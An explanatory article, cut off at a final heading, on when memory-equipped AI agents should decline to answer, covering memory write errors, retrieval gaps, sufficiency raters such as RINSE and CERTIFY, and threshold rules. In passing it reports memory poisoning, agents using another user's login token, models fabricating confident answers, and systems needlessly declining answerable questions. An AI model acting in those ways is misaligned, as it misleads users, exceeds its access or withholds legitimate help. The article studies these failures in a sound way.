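# When an AI agent should decline to answer from its stored memory

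## How stored memory leads an agent to confident errors

An AI agent is an AI model that carries out tasks over several steps, using tools such as a web search, a calendar or a code editor. The model keeps nothing from one session to the next, so developers attach a memory store, an external collection of notes and documents, called entries, that the agent can write to and search. When a question comes in, software retrieves a few entries and adds them to the model's input. A coding assistant can use the store to keep track of a project's conventions, and a personal assistant doesn't have to ask for the user's time zone every session.

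The entries an agent retrieves from memory may lack the answer, hold an outdated one, or record something that never happened. The agent often answers anyway, as fluently as when the entries are good. Declining, also called abstaining, means giving no answer or withholding an action because the support is too weak. Tracing a single entry from the event it records to the answer based on it helps show when an agent should decline.

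### From event to answer

Suppose a user tells a travel assistant about a flight booking. Products handle this differently, but in the commercial memory service documented in Google Cloud's *Agent Platform Memory Bank*, a language model first reads the conversation and extracts whatever falls under a preset list of topics. By default, the list covers personal details, preferences, key events and explicit requests to remember or forget. A sample entry in Google Cloud's *Generate memories* records a round trip between JFK airport in New York and San Francisco, leaving on June 1, 2025 and returning on June 7, and omits anything else the user said about the trip.

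The service then compares the new fact with the entries it holds for the same user. It creates a new entry, updates an old one, or deletes an old one that the new fact contradicts. It stores the result with a scope (a label for whose memory it is) and, if the developer wants, an expiry date.

Some weeks later the user asks when the trip ends. The service converts the question into an embedding, a list of numbers that places texts on similar subjects near one another, and compares it with the embeddings of that user's entries. It returns the closest entries (three by default in Google Cloud's *fetch memories*), each with its distance from the question. The developer's code inserts them into the prompt. The reader, meaning the model that receives the question and the retrieved text, writes "June 7". The same procedure run over documents is called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), and much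 of the evidence about memory comes from RAG experiments.

Much of the damage happens when memories are written. In *Ground Truth First*, Spencer (2026) scripted the lives of fictional users before generating any of their chats and emails, so that the true answer to every question was known in advance, and then compared the script with what two writing procedures had stored. The better procedure still lost or distorted about 15% of the facts. The system missed 24.2% of questions when the underlying fact was damaged or missing in the store, against 1.6% when the entry was clean. Spencer notes that this is a correlation, since some facts may be harder both to record and to answer questions about, and the same model graded both the stored entries and the answers. The system still answered about three-quarters of the questions with damaged or missing entries correctly, which is presumably one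 reason such entries go unnoticed.

Repeated summarising increases the risk of error. Du (2026), in *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents*, imagines an agent that condenses its history several times in a week. A first-day instruction never to call the production database may survive one round of condensing but disappear by the third, after which the agent calls the database. Du calls this summarisation drift. Such losses are hard to notice because, unlike a failed call to an outside service, a wrongly discarded note produces no error message or log entry, only a slightly worse reply.

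An agent can also answer from parametric knowledge, which is what its model learned in training and holds in its weights. A developer can open a stored entry, see its date and delete it, but nobody can point to the place in the weights that holds a user's birthday. The wording of an answer does not reveal which source it came from, so a right answer is weak evidence that the memory worked. Spencer cites a benchmark called MemGym on which leading models got 70 to 85% of the "memory" questions right from training alone, because the questions concerned real people and places.

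An answer is grounded when an identified source supports it, but the source may be wrong. If the airline has since moved the return flight from June 7 to June 9 and nobody told the assistant, the answer "June 7" is grounded but false. A reader that ignored its entries and guessed "June 9" would be right without being grounded. *HaluMem* (Chen, Niu and colleagues, 2025) draws the corresponding distinction between faithfulness errors, where the output departs from the text the model was given, and factual errors, where it departs from the world. A check that compares an answer only with the retrieved entries can find faithfulness errors, but it cannot find factual errors when the entries themselves are wrong.

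### Why the search gives no warning

A similarity search returns results even when the store doesn't contain the answer. It ranks everything in the store by closeness to the question and returns the top few, however far away they are. Many other kinds of lookup come back empty when they find nothing. Chen, Hua and Xiao (2026) point out in *Relevance Is Not Sufficient Evidence* that a web cache reports a miss when it does not have the requested page. If the travel assistant is asked which hotel the trip includes, and the user never mentioned one, the similarity search still returns the flight, the seat preference and perhaps a wedding anniversary.

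On the forum of Pinecone, a company that sells a database for embeddings, a developer complained of getting five results whatever threshold the code set. Someone replied in that thread, *Similarity score treshold not working*, that the product had no minimum-score filter and that queries always return the most similar records. Other products have such a filter. For example, OpenSearch (2024) added a search that returns only items within a chosen distance or above a chosen score.

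A cut-off on the similarity score helps less than it seems to, though. *SeekerGym* (2026), a benchmark for information-seeking agents, includes a worked case from an encyclopedia article on the Maserati MC12. A threshold of 0.60 returned three passages, 0.65 returned only the most relevant one, and 0.70 returned none, because the one relevant passage scored 0.697. Perhaps careful tuning would find the right threshold for a given store, but the deeper problem is that the score measures shared subject matter. Chen, Hua and Xiao give the example of asking when the director of the film *Parasite* was born. A passage naming Bong Joon-ho as the director and another about the film's 2019 award are both on topic, but neither contains a birth year. The agent needs sufficient evidence, meaning passages that contain everything required to derive the answer, and a high score does not establish that it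 has them.

That leaves only the model reading the documents to detect the gap. Chen, Hua and Xiao explicitly instructed twelve open models to reply "unanswerable" when the documents lacked the answer. On 300 questions with insufficient evidence, the models still answered between 40.0% and 99.3% of the time. They also refused up to 29.7% of 300 questions with sufficient evidence. The models had 135 million to 32 billion parameters, which is small by current standards, so the exact rates can't be assumed to apply to the strongest systems. Within that range, size alone did not solve the problem. The largest model answered 48.7% of the questions with insufficient evidence, while one less than half its size answered 40.7%.

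### How an entry or a retrieved set can fail

The flight booking is enough to illustrate the main possibilities.

- The answer is absent: the user asks about a hotel, and the store holds only flights.
- The answer is partial: the user asks what time the return flight lands, and the entry gives only the date.
- The entry is stale, meaning true when written and no longer true: the airline has moved the return to June 9.
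- The entries contradict each other: one gives June 7, another June 9, and both come back.
- The entry was false when written: the user was only comparing fares, and the summarising model recorded a booking.
- The entry is meant for another person or task: the June 7 flight belongs to a colleague who shares the assistant.

The entries an agent retrieves can all be true and still leave out some or all of the evidence it needs, even when that evidence could be found. *MemTrace* (Long, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a simple search could find the conversation containing the answer to each of 300 questions. The search succeeded for 279, but the system under test answered only 59 of those correctly. When the researchers supplied the relevant evidence directly, more than 80% of the failures of this kind became correct answers. Finding the right conversation is a weak test of retrieval,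 however, because the search may still not put the decisive sentence, or the order of two events, where the system can use it.

Stored facts are often out of date because memory systems are bad at updating. Chen, Niu and colleagues tested six systems on their shorter dataset, and five missed more than half of the changes they should have recorded. According to them, the old fact had often never been stored, so the new one had nothing to replace. In one of their examples, a user reports that their health has worsened to "Poor", but the system keeps the earlier improvement to "Good". Systems can also overwrite facts they should keep. Spencer found a case where a permanent allergy was stored in a slot meant for the user's current health and was then replaced by a passing cold.

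Entries that are false from the start mostly come from the summarising model. *RGMem* (2025) describes a conversation about a summer trip to London from which the model extracted five correct facts and a false one about a romantic weekend in Paris. The agent's own remarks can also introduce false entries. In an example from Chen, Niu and colleagues, an assistant calls a user's friend Joseph "Mark", and the system stores the wrong name. Some false entries are deliberate. Google Cloud warns customers about memory poisoning, in which false information gets into the store and the agent acts on it in later sessions.

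Confusing one person with another becomes a realistic risk when several people share one memory store. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026) cites work tracing leaks between users to searches that pool everyone's entries. Google's service guards against this by searching only entries whose scope exactly matches the request. In the experiments in *Whose Credential Is It?* (2026), agents used another user's login mainly when the store lacked the user's own credential for an app and contained only one from another user, worded as if it belonged to the current user. The misuse nearly disappeared when the correct credential was also present. In 29 runs, the official test recorded a success even though the agent had used someone else's access token.

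### Counting answers and refusals

A system that can decline may answer a question correctly, answer it incorrectly, decline correctly because its memory does not support an answer, or decline needlessly. If 70 of 100 questions are answerable from memory, it should answer those 70 and decline the other 30.

| | Answers | Declines |
|---|---|---|
| 70 answerable questions | 66, all rightly | 4, needlessly |
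| 30 unanswerable questions | 14, all wrongly | 16, rightly |

Coverage is the share of questions the system answers, here 80 of 100 (66 right and 14 wrong), or 80%. Accuracy on answered questions is the share of those answers that are right, here 66 of 80, or 82.5%. Over-abstention is the share of questions the system declines when it could have answered them from the available evidence, here 4 of 70 answerable questions, or 5.7%.

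Suppose the same system had never declined, and had got the extra 4 answerable questions right. Coverage would be 100% and accuracy 70%. Declining therefore removed 16 wrong answers and 4 right ones. A more timid version might decline 28 of the 30 unanswerable questions and 20 of the 70 answerable ones. Its accuracy would rise to 96% (50 of 52), which looks excellent, but it would have turned away 20 users whose questions were answerable. Accuracy on answered questions therefore means little without the other two figures.

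The example makes the simplifying assumption that the system correctly answers every answerable question it attempts. The MemTrace results show that this can be far from true. A question also counts as answered wrongly when the system has good evidence but misreads it, and these errors lower accuracy too.

Whether an agent is right to decline depends on whether "available evidence" means the memory store or the original conversation. If the user mentioned a hotel but the writing step dropped it, declining is correct given what was stored but a failure given the conversation. Chen, Niu and colleagues judge answers against the conversation, and count questions left unanswered because of missing memories as omissions. Their best system on the shorter dataset answered 67.2% of questions correctly, gave wrong or fabricated answers to 15.2% and omitted 17.6%.

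A related measure, the hallucination rate, covers only the failures. *MedMemoryBench* (2026), a benchmark of memory in healthcare, defines it as the share of incorrect responses that were unsupported answers rather than refusals. In the example, that is 14 of 18, or 78%. Spencer's most accurate memory system did worse on a similar measure. Of its 132 errors over nine weeks of simulated history, 124 (93.9%) were confident wrong specifics and 8 were abstentions. The share for a plain similarity-search system was only 62.7%, but that is not a reason to prefer it, because it made twice as many errors and gave confident wrong answers to 17.0% of all questions, compared with 12.8% for the more accurate system. Still, the better memory had not made the agent more likely to decline when it failed.

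A memory system can also be too cautious. Mem0, one of thirteen systems that Long and colleagues tested, declined 99.3% of questions about facts the user had never mentioned, the best result of the group. But it also declined 82.5% of questions that rested on a false premise, and corrected the premise in only 14.6%, although the user's history contained the information needed to do so. A low refusal rate doesn't always mean that a system fabricates often, either. The system that refused least often on never-mentioned facts, at 24.8%, made something up in just 10.4% of cases, since graders accepted many replies that were not outright refusals.

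### Where the checks sit

One of the two broad places to intervene is between extraction and storage, where a write gate tests each candidate entry and stores only those that pass. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) calls validation at this point "the missing gate". Of the 435 works it classifies, 269 deal with retrieval and 87 with validation, most of those 87 only implicitly.

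Read-side checks run after retrieval and before the agent releases an answer or takes an action. The agent can check whether the retrieved entries are sufficient before passing them to the model that writes the answer. It can trace an entry back to its source if the store kept the entry's provenance, meaning where it came from and when. It can also compare the finished answer with the retrieved entries. When a check fails, the agent may search again or decline.

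The flight example shows why the position of a check matters. A write gate that compared the entry with the conversation could have rejected the booking the user never made. A sufficiency test would stop the agent from answering the hotel question, and a scope test would stop it from using the colleague's itinerary. The stale return date is harder to catch because it was true when the agent wrote it, so a write gate would have accepted it. It is also sufficient for the question, and the answer "June 7" matches it exactly. To catch the error, the agent has to check the airline's current record or at least find a later entry with the new date.

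## Judging whether the retrieved evidence is enough

Before answering, an agent can check whether the retrieved entries contain an answer. This check requires only the question and the retrieved text.

### What counts as enough

*Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) supplied the definition that later work on this check builds on or competes with. A question and its retrieved text have sufficient context if and only if some answer is plausible given the text. A plausible answer must also be the right kind of thing, so a question about a birthplace needs a location. An agent can apply the definition without knowing the correct answer, which is essential when it has no answer key.

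The formal definition is too weak if read literally. Joren and colleagues rule that the text "Ali lives in Paris" is insufficient for the question "What country does Ali live in?", because there is also a Paris in Texas. But France is surely a plausible answer, so the text seems to meet the formal definition. Their informal definition does exclude it, because it requires all the information needed for a definitive answer and rules out text that is incomplete, inconclusive or contradictory. The text becomes sufficient if it adds that Ali took the train from Paris to Marseille at the weekend, since no train runs from Texas to France. Joren and colleagues call this conclusion "almost certain", so they require practical certainty rather than proof.

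This is still a harsh standard. Few people would hesitate over Texas, and a rater that applied the rule consistently would find another possible reading in many ordinary sentences. An assistant about to buy a ticket to "Cambridge" should be this strict, but most questions don't warrant it.

When a question takes several steps to answer, the reader may combine facts but may not invent the links between them. "Bob's mother was born in New York" does not settle where Bob was born unless the text also states that Bob's mother is Alice and that all of Alice's children were born in New York.

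Joren and colleagues apply a more lenient standard to ambiguous questions. Suppose someone asks what sport Mia plays, and the text describes a Mia from New York who plays basketball and a Mia from California who plays volleyball. This text counts as sufficient because it has the answer whichever Mia the user means. The agent still can't give a single answer, so it has to cover both or ask which one. This seems slightly inconsistent with Ali's case, where the text also allows two answers. The difference is that the Mia text tells the two people apart, while the Ali text leaves open a fact about one person.

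Sufficiency is stricter than relevance, as the on-topic passages about the director of *Parasite* showed. It also differs from entailment, which tests whether the text supports a particular answer. If the text supports that answer, the context is sufficient. But a context can also be sufficient when it supports a different answer from the one on the answer key, for instance when the key concerns one of two people with the same name and the text describes the other. Sufficient evidence can therefore be false, like the stale return date, and Joren and colleagues allow this deliberately.

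### Using a model as the rater

Joren and colleagues automated this judgement by prompting Gemini 1.5 Pro, a Google model from 2024. They instructed the model to list the smaller questions that lead to the answer, including hidden assumptions and any arithmetic. The model then answers each one, explains its conclusion and outputs 1 if the evidence is sufficient or 0 if it is not. The prompt includes one worked example, which asks when the publisher of a railway safety booklet ceased to exist. The label is 1 because the text names the British Railways Board as the publisher and elsewhere gives 2001 as the board's last year.

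A talk by Rashtchian, Joren and colleagues (2025), also titled *Sufficient Context*, gives a harder example. The question is how many Nobel Peace Prize laureates have been assassinated, and the retrieved text contains about 500,000 characters about the laureates. The model labels the text sufficient because it names three laureates who died this way, Rabin, Sadat and King, so a reader can find the answer by counting.

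People labelled 115 question-text pairs from public datasets to test the rater. Many of the insufficient texts mentioned the right names. Gemini agreed with the human label in all but eight cases (93%) with the worked example, and in 87% of cases without it. With so few cases, the true rate with the example could plausibly be anywhere from about 87% to 96%.

A smaller rating model called FLAMe reached 87.8%. It can't read long texts, so Joren and colleagues split them into chunks and called the whole text sufficient if any one chunk was. That rule would miss an answer split across chunks. An entailment model that received the correct answer reached 82.6%. When it accepted a text, it was right 93.8% of the time, but it missed more than a quarter of the sufficient cases, as one would expect if entailment is narrower than sufficiency.

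A judge's overall accuracy doesn't show whether it more often accepts insufficient evidence or rejects sufficient evidence. *S2G-RAG* (2026) describes a judge built into a system that searches repeatedly. On HotpotQA, a dataset of questions that mostly need facts from two Wikipedia articles, the judge wrongly accepted 6.44% of insufficient cases and rejected 31.60% of sufficient ones. An agent that declined whenever this judge rated the evidence insufficient would avoid many unsupported answers, but it would also decline nearly a third of the questions it had the evidence to answer.

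### What models did with weak evidence

Joren and colleagues then used their rater to sort questions from three datasets and examined how 2024 models handled each group. Insufficient text could lead to more wrong answers than no text at all. *Deeper insights into retrieval augmented generation* (Rashtchian and Juan, 2025) reports that Gemma, an open model from Google, answered 10.2% of questions wrongly with no retrieved text and 66.1% wrongly with insufficient text. The comparison probably overstates the effect, because the first figure appears to cover all the questions and the second only those for which the retrieved text was insufficient, which may well be harder.

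Other models also declined less often when given retrieved text. Claude 3.5 Sonnet declined 84.1% of questions without it and 52% with it. Some of that drop is desirable, since retrieved text often contains the answer.

More recent models still have this problem. *Scalable and Reliable Evaluation of AI Knowledge Retrieval Systems* (2026) reports tests that asked models about entities that do not exist. GLM-4.6 made up answers to 10.2% of the questions when it had 32,000 tokens (word fragments) of text to read, and to 78.6% when it had 200,000. Most of the models fabricated more as the text grew longer, though Qwen3-Next-80B's rate fell from 40.9% to 15.2%.

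The other finding from 2024 seems to point the opposite way, since the large models answered correctly in 35 to 62% of the cases where the rater had marked the evidence insufficient. Joren and colleagues think knowledge from training explains most of this. They also list other explanations, such as lucky guesses on yes/no questions, correct guesses about what an ambiguous question meant, and rater error.

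The rater's strictness may explain more of the models' success without enough evidence than they suggest. The rater marked 55.4% of their MuSiQue sample as insufficient, although the dataset's creators consider all of those questions answerable. The success rate is far lower on the 115 cases with human labels. When people judged the evidence insufficient, GPT-4o was right 23.1% of the time and the other four models between 7.7% and 9.6%. Those questions were deliberately difficult and there were only about 50 of them, so the two sets of figures aren't strictly comparable. Still, the finding that models are often right without enough evidence is weaker than the headline range implies.

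Even in the human-labelled cases with enough evidence, the five models answered correctly between 71.4% and 85.7% of the time.

### Judging the passages together

A rater that scores passages one at a time can't tell when a link between them is missing. In *SURE-RAG*, Qiu, Han and Huang (2026) had a small model score each passage as supporting, refuting or neutral towards a proposed answer, and compared ways of combining the scores. If only the strongest score counts, an answer can be accepted because one passage supports part of it, even when evidence for the rest is missing. Averaging the scores can let neutral passages obscure a clear contradiction.

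Their own method feeds a summary of all the scores, including how much they disagree, to a simple classifier. It scored 0.895 on a measure where 1 is perfect, compared with 0.652 for averaging the scores and 0.595 for using only the strongest one. A model that read all the passages joined together did about as well, at 0.889, so much of the benefit seems to come from considering the passages as a set.

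*Knowing When the Evidence Is Enough* (Zhang and Sun, 2026) describes CERTIFY, a system that makes explicit the facts needed to answer a question. For example, determining which of two films came out first requires both release dates. A text that discusses both films at length but dates only one can easily seem sufficient. CERTIFY has a model break the question into single facts and searches for each in turn. It links a passage to a fact only after checking that the passage concerns the right person or thing. It then applies a fixed logical rule, answering only if the linked facts yield the conclusion and otherwise naming what is missing.

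Zhang and Sun paired each question with a version that lacked the evidence needed to answer it. They counted it as a success when a system answered the original correctly or declined to answer the version without the evidence, so always declining would score 50%. With an 8-billion-parameter reader model, CERTIFY scored 78.7% on one dataset and 60.4% on another, MuSiQue. Using a yes/no label from Gemini 2.5 Flash to decide whether to answer from the same passages scored 69.7% and 56.4%.

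The gap came from giving the reader only the passages it needed, which raised its share of right answers from 56.7% to 80.0%. This took an average of 17 to 22 model calls per question. Better judgement doesn't explain the gap, because the two did equally well when Gemini's label was used to decide whether to answer and the answer came from CERTIFY's selected passages.

Zhang and Sun also applied the rule to an agent's log of a text-based game, where it identified every set of earlier turns that made a given action possible. However, the exact requirements of each action were known in the game, while a store of notes about a user has no such list of requirements.

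### RINSE: a cheaper score

Running a large model as a rater on every question is slow and expensive. RINSE, which Chen, Hua and Xiao released in September 2026, runs on a single graphics processor and scores whether the evidence is sufficient before any answer is written. It adds up three scores, each for a different way the evidence can be insufficient. The paper calls the components that produce these scores "readers", although none of them writes an answer.

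The content score measures whether the evidence covers every part of the question. RINSE cuts the question into overlapping windows, each four word fragments long, and finds the best match for each window in two ways: by shared words, with rare words counting more, and with a small ranking model. Each match has to come from a single source, so pieces of unrelated passages can't be combined into a match. A simple classifier turns the results into a number. In the *Parasite* example, where no passage gives a birth year, the window containing "born" should match poorly.

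For the span score, a model with 125 million parameters searches each passage for a stretch of text that could be the answer. It compares the best candidate with the "no answer" option, and RINSE keeps the largest margin across all passages.

The third score, called latent, is meant for answers spread over several passages. RINSE gives Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small language model, the question and the five best-ranked passages. It then takes the model's internal activations, a long list of numbers, and measures how far they point in a fixed direction. That direction is the average difference between the activations for sufficient and insufficient evidence in the training data. The latent score alone reached 0.744, where guessing scores 0.5. Prompting the same model for a verdict, using the prompt from Joren and colleagues, scored 0.540.

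Raw scores tend to rise with the number of passages, even when none of them contains the answer. The best of forty margins will usually beat the best of four. RINSE therefore subtracts the score it would expect for a set of that size, puts the three results on a common scale and adds them:

$$s(q,E)=\sum_{r}\frac{h_r(q,E)-c_r(|E|)-\mu_r}{\sigma_r}$$

Here q is the question, E the set of passages and |E| their number. For each component r, h is the raw score and c the expected score for a set of that size. The corrected scores in the training data have mean μ and standard deviation σ. Suppose the raw span score is 7, sets of that size average 5, and the corrected scores have mean 0 and standard deviation 4. The span component then contributes (7 − 5 − 0)/4, or 0.5.

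Within the range of the training data, c rises with the logarithm of 1 + |E|. But the training sets had at most 22 passages, and some test sets had 120. Extending the trend to sets that large subtracted too much, so Chen, Hua and Xiao added unrelated passages to training sets to learn how scores grow with set size.

The evaluation measures RINSE by pairwise accuracy. Each pair has a sufficient and an insufficient case built from the same example. A method gets one point for scoring the sufficient case higher and half a point for a tie. The table compares RINSE with GPT-6 Luna, an OpenAI model running the prompt from Joren and colleagues, and with Self-RAG, the best earlier method.

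| Dataset | How the insufficient case differs | RINSE | GPT-6 Luna | Self-RAG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD 2.0 | Different question | 0.684 | 0.799 | 0.752 |
| IIRC | Different question, often different passages | 0.926 | 0.813 | 0.688 |
| NeoQA | Needed passage removed | 0.773 | 0.676 | 0.644 |
| HotpotQA | Needed passage replaced | 0.853 | 0.764 | 0.696 |
| MuSiQue | Needed passage replaced | 0.813 | 0.788 | 0.759 |
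| New Wikipedia articles | Different question | 0.973 | 0.864 | 0.939 |
| Average | | 0.837 | 0.784 | 0.746 |

Pairwise accuracy favours RINSE over GPT-6 Luna because Luna gave only yes/no labels, which tied on 26 to 57% of pairs, while RINSE's finer scale rarely leaves a tie. For yes/no labels, pairwise accuracy equals the share of correct labels across the pairs, so Luna was right about 78% of the time. RINSE's 0.837 can't be read as a share of correct labels because it measures how well RINSE ranks the cases within each pair. An agent facing one question has no second case to compare it with, so it needs a fixed threshold.

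With a threshold, RINSE has a modest benefit. The researchers placed it in front of the twelve open models that had often failed to follow the instruction to reply "unanswerable". On average, it cut the share of cases with insufficient evidence that the models answered from 63.6% to 51.1%, but it also cut the share of cases with sufficient evidence that they answered from 86.1% to 78.3%. With equal numbers of both kinds of case, it blocked about five answers to answerable questions for every eight unsupported answers it stopped. RINSE is fast, typically taking 36.5 milliseconds, and a different threshold would give a different balance between the two kinds of blocked answer.

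### How a test can give away its own answers

Researchers usually have to create examples of insufficient evidence, and carelessly made examples contain clues that let a method score well without judging sufficiency. The simplest way to make them is to pair a passage with an unrelated question. Chen, Hua and Xiao found that, on SQuAD 2.0, only counting how many of the question's words appear in the passage scores 0.993 when the examples are made this way, but 0.573 when people wrote the unanswerable questions about the same passage.

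Removing a passage leaves a smaller set, so a method can guess the label from the number of passages. Replacing the passage keeps the number the same, but word overlap with the question can again give the label away. In HotpotQA, the needed passages covered a median of 44.8% of the question's words, weighted by rarity, while their replacements covered only 4.6%. A method that used only the worst-matching passage scored 0.941.

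Adding the same 20 passages to both sides hid that clue and lowered the score to 0.510. But a classifier that saw only the passages, without the question, still scored 0.743, so something else about the replacements made them identifiable.

These clues matter for RINSE's own results. On IIRC, where RINSE has its biggest lead over GPT-6 Luna, counting passages alone scores 0.891. Among the IIRC pairs with equal numbers of passages, the lead disappears: RINSE drops from 0.926 to 0.773, and Luna scores 0.774. RINSE stayed ahead in similar checks on HotpotQA, MuSiQue and NeoQA, although each check removed only one clue. It also led slightly, 0.813 to 0.800, on unaltered sets of five passages returned by real search methods.

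Qiu and colleagues had the same problem. They first adapted SciFact, a dataset of scientific claims, but a method using only text length scored 1.2 times as high as their system, and one using only word overlap scored 1.4 times as high. They kept the dataset as a warning and switched to another, where word overlap still reached 68% of their system's score.

Deleting a passage achieves little if another passage states the same fact or the model remembers it. When Zhang and Sun made their twins, they therefore searched the remaining collection for the deleted fact and removed further copies. They also dropped any question that either of two models could answer in five attempts without documents. Even so, the deleted fact was still somewhere in the collection for an estimated 2.6% of the twins on one dataset and 4.6% on the other.

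### Whether sufficiency depends on the reader

Chen, Hua and Xiao argue that whether evidence is sufficient depends on the question and the passages, not on which model reads them. Their best evidence comes from NeoQA, which uses invented news events so that no model could have learned the answers in training. On NeoQA, four methods that judge a generated answer, for example by asking the model how likely it is to be right, scored between 0.503 and 0.520. The model's confidence stayed high even when the passages didn't support its answers. RINSE, which doesn't use a generated answer, scored 0.773. Developers can also keep using a method that judges only the evidence when they switch to another model, whereas training a model to decline changes only that model.

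But no text contains everything needed to derive an answer from it. In the Ali case, the reader has to know that Marseille is in France. Joren and colleagues' rater marked a text insufficient for the question of who first voiced the character whose series includes *Mickey's Safari in Letterland*. The text describes the game and names Walt Disney as the voice of Mickey Mouse, but doesn't connect the game to the Mickey Mouse series. Most people would call that enough, and it is hard to see why we should assume that readers know the geography but not this connection.

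Sufficiency therefore depends on the question, the evidence, and the background knowledge that a reader may assume. Chen, Hua and Xiao are right if that knowledge is what any competent reader knows, and the verdict is then the same for every model. But if it includes whatever a particular model happens to know, the verdict changes with the model, and the check can no longer distinguish an answer the evidence supports from one the model remembers.

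The choice matters most for public facts, which models have often learned in training. Declining whenever the evidence is insufficient would lose correct answers, so Joren and colleagues combine the rater's label with the model's confidence. For a user's private affairs, the stricter reading loses fewer correct answers, since no model learned in training when this user's flight returns. But it must still allow some background knowledge. If an entry gives the departure airport only as "JFK" and the user asks which city the flight leaves from, the agent should answer New York. A rater for a memory store therefore needs instructions on what background knowledge it may assume.

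## Choosing between answering, searching again and declining

Whether the agent should answer depends on how likely it is to be right and how much harm a mistake would do. An entry that is probably right is good enough for suggesting a restaurant, but declining may be better when an error could make a traveller miss a flight.

### The threshold rule

Suppose a right answer is worth 1 point, a wrong answer loses c points and declining scores 0. If an answer has probability p of being right, giving it scores on average

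$$p-(1-p)c$$

Answering beats declining when this is greater than 0, which rearranges to

$$p>\frac{c}{1+c}$$

If c is 1, the agent should answer whenever it is more likely to be right than wrong. If c is 3, it should answer only when its chance of being right is above 75%, and if c is 9, only when that chance is above 90%. This is a form of Chow's rule, which C. K. Chow published in 1970 for recognition systems that could reject a case instead of classifying it.

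Few people could name their own c. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) note in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* that a penalty of 3 leads to the same decisions as 75% credit for declining and no penalty for mistakes. The second version is easier to think about, because users can ask themselves what chance of being correct an answer would need before they preferred it to "I don't know".

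Scoring a refusal at 0 is a simplification. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021) covers the general case, in which every refusal carries a penalty. If declining loses d points, the threshold for answering drops to (c − d)/(1 + c). With c at 3 and d at 0.4, the agent should answer when it is more than 65% confident. If people stop using an assistant because it declines too often, d was set too low.

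The right c varies with the question, and Kalai and colleagues illustrate this by contrasting a made-up expansion of an acronym with a made-up capacity limit for a lift. They also note that the December 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec, the company's public description of how its models should behave, only ranks the outcomes, placing a right answer above no answer and no answer above a wrong one. Any c above 0 fits that ranking, which is compatible with a threshold of 1% or 99%, so a developer has to supply the number.

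### When the agent misjudges its chances

The rule uses the true probability that an answer is right, but the agent has only an estimate. An agent is calibrated if 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are right, and likewise at other confidence levels. Suppose only 60% of those answers are right. With c at 3, the agent still answers, because 80% is above the 75% threshold, and it loses an average of 0.6 points per answer. An underconfident agent misses points by declining too often. If it reports 70% confidence when it is right 90% of the time, it declines questions that would have earned it an average of 0.6 points each.

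Chow's rule doesn't need exact probabilities, because only errors in the probability that cross the threshold change the decision. As *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out, if the threshold is 80%, it makes no difference whether the true figure is 88% or 96%. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) therefore overstates the requirement when it objects that the rule is optimal only with exact probabilities, which nobody has.

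Kalai and colleagues put the scoring rule in the prompt and gave 4,326 short factual questions to Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5, which were among the leading models when the tests ran in February 2026. With one exception, the models declined more as the stated threshold rose. All four scored above zero when the penalty for a mistake was 1 point, but below zero when it was 3 or 9. At those higher penalties, a program that declined every question would have scored higher than any of them.

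Small open models barely respond to the confidence threshold stated in the prompt. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tested 12 versions of models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. At a stated threshold of 75%, adding a line that told the model to reply with only its answer or "I abstain" raised the average refusal rate from 20% to 91%. With that line in place, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% lowered the refusal rate by 0.8 percentage points. The models hardly followed the threshold even when the prompt stated the probability that their answer was right. A developer who saw only the 91% refusal rate might easily conclude, wrongly, that the model was applying the threshold.

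The alternative is to apply the threshold in software. The developer asks the model whether its answer is correct, reads the probability it assigns to "yes", and uses questions with known answers to learn how often answers with that probability are right. The software then compares the corrected probability with the threshold. On one 7-billion-parameter model, with c at 3, using the uncorrected probability lost 0.89 points per question. Correcting it with 100 labelled questions reduced the loss to 0.04, and using 200 produced a gain of 0.02.

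Correction can't add information that the score lacks. With the corrected threshold at the 75% setting, Moon's 12 models answered 17% of questions overall, and 82% of those answers were right. They averaged about 0.05 points per question, and the correction used labels from the same test questions. A selector that answered exactly the questions each model got right would have averaged about 0.48.

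### Adding the sufficiency label

A memory agent can use its rating of the evidence as well as the reader's confidence. Joren and colleagues combine these two signals in a method they call selective generation.

For open models, the method samples 20 answers to each question and asks the model five times whether an answer is correct. That is too expensive for commercial models, so the method asks them for their two most likely answers, with a probability for each. The small rater FLAMe supplies the sufficiency label. A logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum of these signals into a probability, is then trained on past questions to predict wrong answers. The system declines when the resulting score falls below a chosen threshold, which requires no change to the model that answers.

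Joren and colleagues report the results as accuracy-coverage curves. Each curve shows how accuracy changes as the score threshold for answering is lowered and the system answers a larger share of the questions (its coverage). The left end shows accuracy on the few answers the system is surest of, and the right end shows accuracy when it never declines. Two methods that use the same answers have the same accuracy at the right end, so the useful comparison is the difference in accuracy at equal coverage. An invented example with 100 questions shows how to choose a point on the curve.

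| Answered | Right | Accuracy | Points if c = 1 | Points if c = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 28 | 93% | 26 | 22 |
| 50 | 42 | 84% | 34 | 18 |
| 70 | 56 | 80% | 42 | 14 |
| 100 | 65 | 65% | 30 | −40 |

When c is 3, answering 30 questions scores higher than answering 70, even though accuracy on the 70 is 80%, above the 75% threshold. The 40 extra answers lower the score because only 70% of them were right, and the threshold applies to them, not to the average.

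Adding the sufficiency label raised accuracy on answered questions by 2 to 10% over confidence alone. On HotpotQA, the gain was over 10% for Gemma 27B when the system answered the fewest questions, and over 5% for Gemini 1.5 Pro when it answered about 70% of them. Gemma showed no gain on MuSiQue, and the regression gave the label a weight of zero. Gemma got only 18.4% of the MuSiQue questions right overall, and Joren and colleagues think its confidence already predicted most of its errors.

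A regression fitted to these public questions would probably give the sufficiency label too little weight in a personal memory store, because training doesn't cover a user's private affairs. Developers would need to refit it on questions about stored memories.

The agent can also decide earlier, by leaving a doubtful memory out of the prompt. *Learning When to Remember* (2026) tests this for coding agents. It argues that a wrong memory in the prompt is harder to notice than a wrong answer and affects every later step. Without the option to leave out ambiguous memories, the system's rate of wrongly inserted memories rose from 0.0% to 17.5%.

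### Thresholds with a guarantee

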